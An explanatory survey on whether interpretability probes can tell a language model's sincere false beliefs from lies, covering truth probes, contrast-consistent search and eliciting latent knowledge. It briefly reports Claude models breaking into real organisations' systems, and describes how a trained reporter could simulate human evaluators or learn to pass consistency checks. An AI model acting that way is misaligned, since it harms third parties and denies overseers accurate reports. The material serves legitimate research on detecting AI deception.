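# Can interpretability detect an AI model that is sincerely wrong?

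## What it means for a model to be sincerely wrong

A large language model is sincerely wrong when it states something false and its internal states encode the same falsehood as true. This differs from lying, where the model's internal states encode one thing and its answer asserts another. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside trained models, hope to catch some false statements by examining a model's internal states as well as its output, and much of their work on this is about lying.

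Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed break-ins by its Claude models at three real organisations to a false belief that the organisations' systems were part of an exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

### Truth, represented belief and stated belief

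Any account of sincere error has to distinguish between what is true, the model's represented belief, and its stated belief. The represented belief is what the model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text) encode as true, so far as some method can read them. The stated belief is what the model says is true in its answer or its written reasoning. Whether a represented belief is really a belief is disputed, and the phrase is used here only as a label for what a method reads.

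*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems say, has a word for each link between the three. A system is honest if it states only what it believes, undeluded if it believes only what is true, and truthful if it states only what is true. For every sentence S:

- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system is truthful if it is both honest, stating only what it believes, and undeluded, believing only what is true. If it states something false, either it does not believe the statement or it believes it and is deluded. A perfectly honest system can therefore keep stating falsehoods as long as it holds false beliefs. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly divides failures of truthfulness into dishonesty and "capability failures", in which a model expresses beliefs that happen to be incorrect.

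Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, score a model's honesty by comparing its statement with its belief, and separately score its accuracy by comparing its belief with the facts. They built the test partly because developers often present accuracy scores as evidence of honesty, which makes a model look more honest when it has only learned more facts.

### Four cases

The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, since the capital is Canberra. A model may represent the sentence as true or false, and may assert or deny it.

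| The model represents the sentence as | The model says | Case | Do representation and statement match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sydney is the capital | Sincere error | Yes |
| False | Sydney is the capital | Knowing falsehood | No |
| True | Sydney is not the capital | Right by accident | No |
| False | Sydney is not the capital | Correct | Yes |

People can also say something false without lying, or say something true while trying to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each. In the first, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The enemy has none, but George is not lying if he does not believe his statement to be false. The second comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner who thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins tries to mislead his interrogators by telling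 them that the man is in the cemetery, and the man turns out to be there. Similarly, a model told to answer every geography question wrongly could give a true answer when it follows the instruction but is mistaken about the fact.

"Knowing falsehood" is a wider term than "lie". On the traditional definition, a liar also intends the hearer to believe the statement, so a model playing a character who is bad at geography may utter a knowing falsehood without lying. *Truthful AI* instead defines a lie without reference to belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. This matters partly because a system that benefits from a falsehood can satisfy a rule demanding honesty either by telling the truth or by coming to believe the falsehood. *Truthful AI* describes how training that rewards both honesty and certain false statements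 could push a system towards believing those statements without anyone intending it.

A more ordinary source of sincere error is the training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists factual errors in large training corpora as one cause of false output, because models can reproduce them. But reproducing an error does not show that the model represents it as true. A model may repeat a popular mistake about Sydney because the preceding text resembles text that contains the mistake, even if the model encodes the sentence as false.

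The table also has no row for a model that represents nothing definite about the question. For general-knowledge questions, *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that a wrong answer more often comes from a model making something up than from a false belief it has learned. A model with no settled representation of Australia's capital can still name a large Australian city. Ren and colleagues record "no belief" when a model lacks the knowledge or answers inconsistently. The word "hallucination" does not separate these cases from false beliefs. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) notes that the term has no agreed definition and describes hallucinations as often being "honest mistakes". Calling an answer a sincere error in the strict sense requires positive evidence that the model represents the falsehood as true, not just evidence that it did not lie.

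### Why the two failures need different checks

Suppose an investigator had a perfect readout of a model's represented beliefs. If the model knowingly gave the false answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the readout would show that the model represented that claim as false. The investigator could detect the conflict without looking up the capital. This is a large part of the appeal of lie detection by interpretability, because it could work on questions whose answers people cannot check.

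The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show after various actions. Some of these actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model represents the tampering internally, but nothing on camera reveals it. The problem is how to train the model to report such hidden knowledge. If the model wrongly represented the cameras as intact, it would have no hidden knowledge of the tampering to report, and even a perfect readout would return "intact".

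When a model is sincerely wrong, the readout and the answer agree, just as they do when a model correctly says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Investigators need other evidence to tell the two cases apart. This could come from outside the model, such as from an atlas or an experiment, or from the model's other internal representations. For instance, the model might represent Australia's parliament as sitting in Canberra, which fits badly with Sydney being the capital. Neither kind of evidence is a mismatch between what the model represents and what it states about the sentence in question. Checking for that mismatch tests honesty directly and falsity only indirectly, so the check also flags a model that says something true by accident while representing it as false.

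An experiment on lie detection can leave out sincere errors by design. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The experimenters sample five answers to each question and discard the questions the assistant gets wrong. This suits their purpose, which is to test whether a detector can recover knowledge that a model demonstrably has and then contradicts in role-play. But it means the detectors are never tested on a question where the model's default belief is wrong.

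### Systematic errors and slips

Two models might both answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The first answers "Canberra" when the question is rephrased as "Which city is Australia's seat of government?", so its original answer was a slip. The second still answers "Sydney", tells a traveller to go there to see the federal parliament, and describes Canberra as an inland city that is not the capital. Its error is systematic, meaning that it recurs across rephrasings, related questions and contexts.

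*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building systems that process language, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which share a cause and so can be removed in large numbers by a single repair. For systems built on language models, it recommends checking whether errors change with the wording of the prompt, because errors that do suggest sensitivity to surface form. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Some models may get this wrong because the wording may be rare in training text.

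Ren and colleagues test for belief using the same kind of consistency. They argue that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will also direct a traveller there when asked the way from the south of France to the capital. They ask the model about a proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no proposition. This evidence consists entirely of the model's statements, which support an inference about what the model represents but do not show it directly.

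A narrower notion is the self-consistent error, which is identified by asking a model the same question repeatedly in the same words. Language models usually choose each next word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so identical questions can get different answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the answer a model gives with the randomness switched off, then draw fifteen more with it on. They call the original answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and all fifteen others mean the same thing. Such an error need not be systematic, because rewording the question might still change the answer.

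Sincerity is separate from either kind of consistency. A model trained to deny some fact will deny it everywhere, which makes the falsehood systematic but not sincere. An error can also be sincere but not systematic, as when a model encodes Sydney as Australia's capital under one odd phrasing and nowhere else. Errors that are both sincere and systematic are especially hard to find. Asking again and taking the majority answer corrects many slips, but it only makes a systematic error look better supported.

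### How researchers read and change internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, with each layer computing a new list at every position from the lists at that position and the ones before it. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation, and in a large model it contains thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because an activation can't reflect text that comes after it, researchers often read the activation at the last word of a statement, where it can reflect the whole statement.

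Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers in advance, so researchers need an instrument for reading them. The commonest is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a simple classifier to each layer of image-recognition models and compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. The probe learns and the model stays fixed. To build one for truth, a researcher would:

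1. Collect statements with known labels, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Lyon is the capital of France" (false).
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activation h at a chosen layer and position.
3. Find weights w and a constant b so that the probe's output, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), comes close to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. Here w·h means multiplying each number in the activation by its own weight and adding up the results.
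4. Score the probe on statements held out of its training.

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the activations for true and false statements separate along this direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

The last step matters because a probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels. Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from such an overfitted probe would be meaningless. Holding out a whole topic is a stricter test, because a probe trained on capital cities and tested on chemistry cannot succeed by detecting some quirk of sentences about cities.

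A successful probe supports only limited conclusions. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the method, probing can indicate which information the activations encode or make easy to extract, and the researcher must choose the property beforehand. When that property is truth, the researcher also supplies the labels and has to pick training statements that the model probably gets right. Otherwise the labels differ from the beliefs the model represents, and it is unclear which of the two the probe has learned to predict. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is missing, since it may be present in a form the probe can't use. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a dump of raw computer data, which holds more information than the picture but wouldn't warn a person in time.

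Probing alone also cannot show that the model uses the information a probe finds. Steering tests this by changing activations during a run. In the simplest form, a researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. If steering along a truth direction changes the model's verdict on "Sydney is the capital of Australia" from false to true, and steering equally strongly in a random direction does not, then the truth direction has some influence on the model's output, but the experiment does not show which verdict is correct.

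Many current models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before they answer or act. Anyone can read it without a probe, but it counts as stated belief because it is still text the model produces. Anthropic cautions that models do not always include everything they are thinking. A model that calls Sydney the capital of Australia in its chain of thought could be sincerely wrong or could know that the claim is false.

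Researchers often grade probes and other detectors by AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. For example, suppose a lie detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

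AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. It does not set the score at which to raise an alarm, and when lies are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can flag more honest answers than lies. AUROC also depends on which answers the researcher counts as positive. For a lie detector, a sincere error about Sydney counts as an honest answer, so a detector with an AUROC of 1 would score it below every lie.

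## Arguments over what reading a belief could show

A high AUROC shows that a probe ranks statements well, but it doesn't show that the probe has found what the model believes. Whether it has depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief by how much inner structure they require. Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a readiness to behave in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, you believe that Canberra is Australia's capital if you tend to act in ways that would satisfy your desires in a world where this and your other beliefs were true. Interpretationists say that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its actions if we assume it is rational. Representationalists also require an inner state that carries the content of the belief, and a probe needs such a state to read.

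### What would make an internal state a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives practical reasons for looking inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, see every activation, edit it and run the model again. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that researchers should look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model then uses to work out what to write. They propose four criteria for belief, which an internal state can meet to varying degrees.

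Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. A state fails if it marks "Lyon is the capital of France" as true as often as "Paris is the capital of France." If a model performed well while its tags were mostly wrong, something other than the tags would have to explain the performance. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which says that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

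So a false belief can only show up as an exception in a state that is otherwise accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and expect researchers to find a reliable method for identifying true beliefs before they can detect systematically false ones. Accuracy also can't show whether a probe tracks truth or something that closely matches it. Test statements need settled answers, which rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and on settled questions "true" nearly always coincides with "believed by most Westerners". The two differ on popular mistakes, where someone looking for sincere errors needs to know which of them the probe has found.

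Coherence requires that the tags fit together. If the model tags "Paris is the capital of France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not the capital of France" as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change its tag. Some early truth probes failed this test. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such probes also fail for conceptual reasons. Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but exactly one of the two must be true. Coherence is a weak test by itself, though, because statements about a consistent fictional world also fit together.

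Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. If a high reading of some internal state meant "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about numbers, a probe calibrated on cities would classify every correct belief about numbers as a mistake. A model whose code varied by subject in this way might still have beliefs in some sense, but investigators couldn't read them on a subject where they had no known answers to calibrate against.

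The use criterion requires that the tags affect the model's behaviour as beliefs should. Suppose a model, asked what to take out in the rain, picks an umbrella over a newspaper. A researcher then pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the model carries but doesn't rely on, and the state fails the criterion. This criterion is hard to apply widely because the right change in behaviour depends on what the model is trying to do, and accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for advising them honestly.

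### Beliefs as patterns in behaviour

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) instead defines belief by behaviour. On this account, a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it will do. Programmers already reason this way when they decide that a coding assistant is confused because it thinks the project uses one packaging tool when it uses another. They add a line to the prompt and the confusion goes away, so they have found and corrected a false belief without examining the model's activations.

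Smith and colleagues allow that an explicit internal representation might be enough for belief, but deny that belief requires one. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program may have no component that represents them, because it finds each one separately by searching through possible moves. Smith and colleagues use the example to discuss deception, but it also applies to sincere false beliefs. If a model could act in every way as though Sydney were Australia's capital without any single internal state that marks the claim as true, a probe that found no such state would not show that the model lacked the belief.

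Smith and colleagues also doubt that behaviour can settle what today's models believe. They told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim under ordinary questioning. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a sincere error. Inferring beliefs from behaviour also requires knowing what the agent wants. Biologists can assume that an animal wants to eat and to escape predators, but no comparable list exists for language models. And if a model only converses, there are no other actions to compare with what it says.

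In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence on context inside the model. They asked for the capital of France, sometimes after a claim that it was New York. They copied the model's activations as it reasoned into a second run, which asked the model to describe what they represented, and recorded how often the descriptions mentioned each city. The score is the share of layers and positions that yield "Paris" minus the share that yield "New York". Across many such questions, the median score for Google's Gemma was 0.45 when the prompt made no false claim. It fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post and to −0.40 when it attributed the claim to Encyclopaedia Britannica. In Meta's Llama the score fell from 0.61 to 0.27 and 0.20, which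 means the right answer still appeared more often than the false one.

These shifts influence answers. The researchers could steer the final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases by amplifying one of the two candidates. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. They chose this definition partly because the truth is hard to separate from the model's own view of it. A score favouring New York therefore doesn't show that Gemma had come to accept New York as the capital.

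A more direct reply to the doubts about attribution comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask whether a single number z between 0 and 1, standing for a model's degree of belief, can predict its answers to many different questions about the same unknown. For each yes-or-no decision they assume

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β · ln(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0,

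where p is the chance that the model says yes, and α and β are constants fitted to that kind of decision. The formula forces the chance of "yes" to rise with z. For example, if a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.4, it should recommend a test when told to do so above a probability of one third. It should also accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

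Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 such questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and forecasting social science experiments. They inferred z from some answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed better odds to make the same decision when it was presented as a bet. The beliefs also varied with context. When a model wrote several different passages of reasoning about one case, differences between the passages explained about half the variation in the probabilities it then gave. Smolin and Wilder therefore think it is sometimes useful to assign a belief to one running instance of a model instead of to the model in general.

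This makes a good case that capable models have beliefs stable enough to be wrong, at least in decisions of this kind, but it offers little help in finding out when they are wrong. A model that mistakenly gives a sick patient a 2% chance of disease will predictably decline the test and refuse the bet. Smolin and Wilder also found that, for capable models, once z is known, the individual answers usually add little information about what is true. Asking about the same unknown from more angles measures the belief more accurately but does little to show whether it is true.

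### The labelling problem in numbers

Suppose a model represents each of 1,000 statements as true or false and is right about 950 of them. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would score 95% against the truth, missing only the 50 statements the model gets wrong. But training the probe on true labels penalises it for matching the model's beliefs on those 50 statements. Whether the probe then departs from those beliefs depends on whether the activations contain some other cue to the right answer and whether the probe is flexible enough to use it.

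Human labellers also make mistakes. If they share 20 of the model's 50 errors and make no others, three ideal probes, each following a different thing, would score as follows.

| What the probe follows | Agreement with the truth | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The model's beliefs | 95% | 97% |
| The labels | 98% | 100% |
| The truth | 100% | 98% |

The probe that reads beliefs scores lowest in both columns, so a researcher who picks the highest-scoring probe will discard it. A researcher who keeps it and checks where it disagrees with the labels will find 30 errors. The model, the probe and the labellers all agree on the other 20, so comparing them will not reveal those errors.

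*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for scoring a model against fallible human judgments:

r = s·θ + a·(1 − θ)

Here θ is the model's real accuracy, s is the share of its right answers that people mark as right, a is the share of its wrong answers that people mark as right, and r is the accuracy it appears to have. With θ = 0.95, s = 1 and a = 20/50 = 0.4, r is 0.97, the figure in the table. Someone who knows s and a from another source can calculate θ from r: θ = (r − a) / (s − a) = (0.97 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.95. This gives the number of hidden errors but doesn't identify which statements are wrong. Estimating a also requires a better authority than the labellers, at least for a sample.

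Training only on statements that the model gets right avoids penalising a probe for following belief, but it doesn't reward the probe for doing so either, because all three probes score 100% on those 950 statements.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The same ambiguity is central to the "eliciting latent knowledge" problem. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out a version of it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. In their version, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and part of the AI is a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The developers add a reporter to this predictor, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence, and hope it will still answer correctly in scenes that people can't follow.

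Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake and the predictor represents the swap, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. In the simple training scenes they give identical answers, so the training data can't favour either. If the labellers make mistakes that the predictor doesn't, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

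Better labels help only up to a point. ARC considers having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and label the scenes using their inside knowledge. That defeats a reporter that simulates a naive observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer. ARC also notes that the operator's trick may occasionally fool the AI as well. The direct translator would then honestly report the AI's sincere but mistaken belief, and training would penalise it for a wrong answer. The belief-reading probe was marked down for the same reason.

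ARC is fairly optimistic that labelling mistakes can be handled. Developers could penalise only answers that people are sure are wrong, train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might have slipped, and recheck the examples that most influence the reporter. If an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. ARC thinks a more basic difficulty is that both reporters fit even perfect data.

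Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally however its environment changes. They prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will end up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, so long as it doesn't favour one robustly capable agent over another. The result rules out a guarantee of honesty, which is weaker than showing that training will fail, and it doesn't rule out success with feedback based on a model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will then answer as an ideal evaluator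 would want.

Even a complete solution would deliver only honest answers, which Friedl and colleagues define as reporting whatever the agent thinks most probable. In one example, an agent reports the weather from a station whose wind gauge has jammed at zero. The agent will estimate the wind some other way if it learns of the jam, but otherwise it could honestly report a calm day during a gale. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are true when an agent is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly, so sincere errors arise only when at least one of those conditions fails.

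### Whether a perfect readout can reveal an error

If a model believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, a perfect readout of its activations would be the same in a world where Sydney really was the capital and the activations were identical. Nothing computed from the readout alone can therefore show whether the belief is true. The same argument applies to all of a model's beliefs at once. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people who control a model's training text and prompts could in principle deceive it about everything, as Descartes's imaginary demon does to its victim. If they did this thoroughly enough, each false belief would be supported by others.

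This argument rules out proving an error from the model's internals, but investigators often don't need proof. If beliefs that a model holds at 60% confidence turn out false far more often than those it holds at 99%, then low confidence is evidence of error, though it doesn't prove that any particular belief is false. The argument also allows a readout to be useful in combination with other information. A readout could help in four ways: it could be compared with an outside check, reveal contradictions between beliefs, reveal internal doubt, or expose the grounds on which a belief rests.

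An outside check, such as an atlas, can expose a false answer without interpretability. A readout can also show whether the model was sincere, and catch false beliefs that it acts on but never states. The outside check has to make different mistakes from the model's, which is hard to arrange when the model learned from the same books that the checkers consult. In the worked example, the outside check finds 30 errors out of 50. On questions at the edge of knowledge, there may be no check until someone makes a new observation. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and were off by about one degree. Johann Galle corrected the figure in 1846 when he observed the planet through a telescope.

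Contradictions among a model's beliefs could reveal an error without an outside source of truth. Suppose a readout shows that a model represents three claims as true: Sydney is Australia's capital, the federal parliament sits in the capital, and the federal parliament sits in Canberra. At least one must be false, though the readout doesn't show which. The readout has to be coherent and uniform enough that the contradiction can be attributed to the model rather than the probe. A probe that misreads the word "not", for example, would produce contradictions that aren't in the model. Someone also has to think of comparing those three claims. The method misses any error that is consistent with the model's other beliefs, as a thoroughly systematic error would be.

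A trained reporter might also learn to pass consistency checks. ARC describes an action that helps to tamper with the vault's camera in a way that people don't understand. Given that action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the diamond really being safe. A human simulator's answers reflect only that the diamond often looks safe afterwards, so it gives each explanation about 25% and almost never reports both together. Developers could penalise that pattern, but ARC also explains how a reporter could search for such patterns and adjust its answers to remove them without becoming more honest.

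Internal doubt would help investigators find false beliefs if a model's activations carried less confidence than its answers express. Suppose, in the worked example, that internal confidence is low for 35 of the 50 false beliefs and 95 of the 950 true ones. An investigator who checked all 130 would find an error in about one in four, compared with one in twenty if they checked beliefs at random. This requires a readout of degrees of belief, and evidence from checkable questions that low readings go with mistakes. The readout also has to improve on asking the model how confident it is. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

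The 15 confident errors in this example would go undetected. A model that has read the same mistake many times may not doubt it. Doubt can also change for reasons unrelated to the facts. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told models that their memory for facts was unreliable, the median lead of the right answer fell from 0.45 to 0.42 in Gemma and from 0.61 to 0.56 in Llama.

Finally, a readout could show what a belief rests on. If an investigator can't measure the wind but learns that the weather agent's belief depends entirely on one gauge, they can inspect the gauge. Herrmann and Levinstein have a similar use in mind for models that assess job candidates, since a model might rely on race or gender while giving different reasons for its recommendation. This takes more than a probe for truth. Researchers have to find which representations a belief depends on, confirm it by changing them,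 and then judge whether the grounds are good. Even that wouldn't settle whether the belief is true, because bad grounds sometimes lead to true beliefs and good evidence sometimes misleads. Some beliefs may have no grounds to find, if the model simply absorbed a sentence that it met many times in training. And if a model's grounds involve physics that no human understands, as in one of ARC's vault scenarios, an investigator could see them in full and still be unable to tell whether the model had made a mistake. Current tools are far from being able to show a model's grounds in full. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, concludes from tests on 13 specially trained models that today's lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

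## Probes trained on true and false statements

Most attempts to read beliefs from a model start with statements that people have labeled true or false. Later work builds on methods from 2022 and 2023, which researchers tried on models far weaker than today's. The difference-of-means probe uses the labels, while contrast-consistent search tries to work without them.

### The difference between two averages

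Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected statements so simple and uncontroversial that the model would probably get them right, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan." They ran each one through Meta's LLaMA-13B and recorded the activation at the full stop, in layer 13. Their probe needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

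w = m_true − m_false

A statement with activation h then gets the score

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h − c)))

where c is the average activation of the dataset that the statement comes from. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, that the true statements averaged (4, 2), and that the same number of false ones averaged (1, 3). Then w = (3, −1) and c = (2.5, 2.5). For a statement with activation (4, 4), w·(h − c) = 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 3, so p is about 0.95 and the probe classifies the statement as true.

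Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, finds the boundary that best separates the training statements. If another property overlaps with truth in the activations, the fit tilts the boundary to cancel it, and the probe's direction may then differ from the one along which truth varies. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones avoids this, and the resulting probes generalised slightly better to new subjects.

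Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", classified Spanish–English translations as correct or incorrect with over 92% accuracy. The probes were detecting more than how likely the text was. LLaMA-13B assigns a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text generally did poorly at separating true from false statements.

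The directions did not always agree. The direction from statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one from the same statements with "not" added. Marks and Tegmark's preferred explanation is that each direction mixes truth with another feature that correlates with it in that dataset. Suppose t is the direction for truth and a is the direction for a close association between two names, such as Beijing and China. Among plain statements, the true ones contain the associated names, so the difference of means is t + a. Among negated statements, the false ones do, so it is t − a. The product (t + a)·(t − a) equals |t|² − |a|², so the two directions are at right angles when t and a are equally long. Averaging them leaves t, which would explain why training on both kinds of statement helped.

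To test whether the model uses the direction, Marks and Tegmark gave it two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to mark. They first looked for the activations that mattered, by copying activations one at a time from a run in which the third translation was right into a run in which it was wrong. One influential group lay at the end of the statement, in layers 7 to 13. They then added w to those activations, scaled so that it would carry the average false statement to the average true one. If D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

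(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model marked false statements TRUE as confidently as it marks true ones. For true statements, the researchers subtracted w and measured the effect in the other direction.

| Source of the direction | Effect on false statements | Effect on true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
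| Cities and their negations, difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 |

In the strongest case, the model went from an average of 77% for TRUE to 92% for FALSE, which is good evidence that the direction affects the model's verdicts. The evidence that the direction represents only truth is weaker, because a difference of means computed from likely and unlikely text, with no facts involved, had more than half as much effect on false statements.

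The method also doesn't fully show how to check a single claim, because subtracting c places the boundary in the middle of each dataset. That placement suits a dataset with about as many true statements as false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that their training data often did not determine where the boundary should go on a new subject, and they left that problem open. They also acknowledge that they cannot use their statements to separate "true" from "commonly believed".

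### Searching without labels

Training a probe on correct labels penalizes it whenever it reproduces the model's mistaken beliefs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the model's activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation, without using labels during training.

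CCS turns each question into a pair of texts. For "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", x+ is the question followed by "Yes" and x− is the question followed by "No". The two activations differ in their last word as well as in which text is true, so the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe p then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

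[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency. If "Yes" has probability 0.8, "No" should have 0.2. A probe could make that term zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term penalises hedging and is zero only if one of the two texts gets a probability of zero.

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3, the consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is 0.10. The probe's answer is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), here (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75, so it classifies "Yes, Sydney is the capital" as true. If the probe instead gave "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.8, the loss would still be 0.10. CCS therefore doesn't penalise a probe for reading a false belief. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test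 questions, which required labels.

Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting for any bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the models give more wrong answers. This did not work on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS applied to its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

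That result suggests hidden knowledge in a model that had imitated bad examples, but it provides little evidence about sincere errors. When CCS gives a wrong answer, the model may hold a false belief, or the probe may have found something other than the model's beliefs. The CCS loss doesn't help distinguish these cases.

### What the early probes picked up

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. The probe is a small neural network that learns from labelled examples, and they trained it on activations from a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They always tested it on a subject that was not in its training data. Then they added "not" to some of the test sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The ranges in this table cover three late layers of the model.

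| Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41% |
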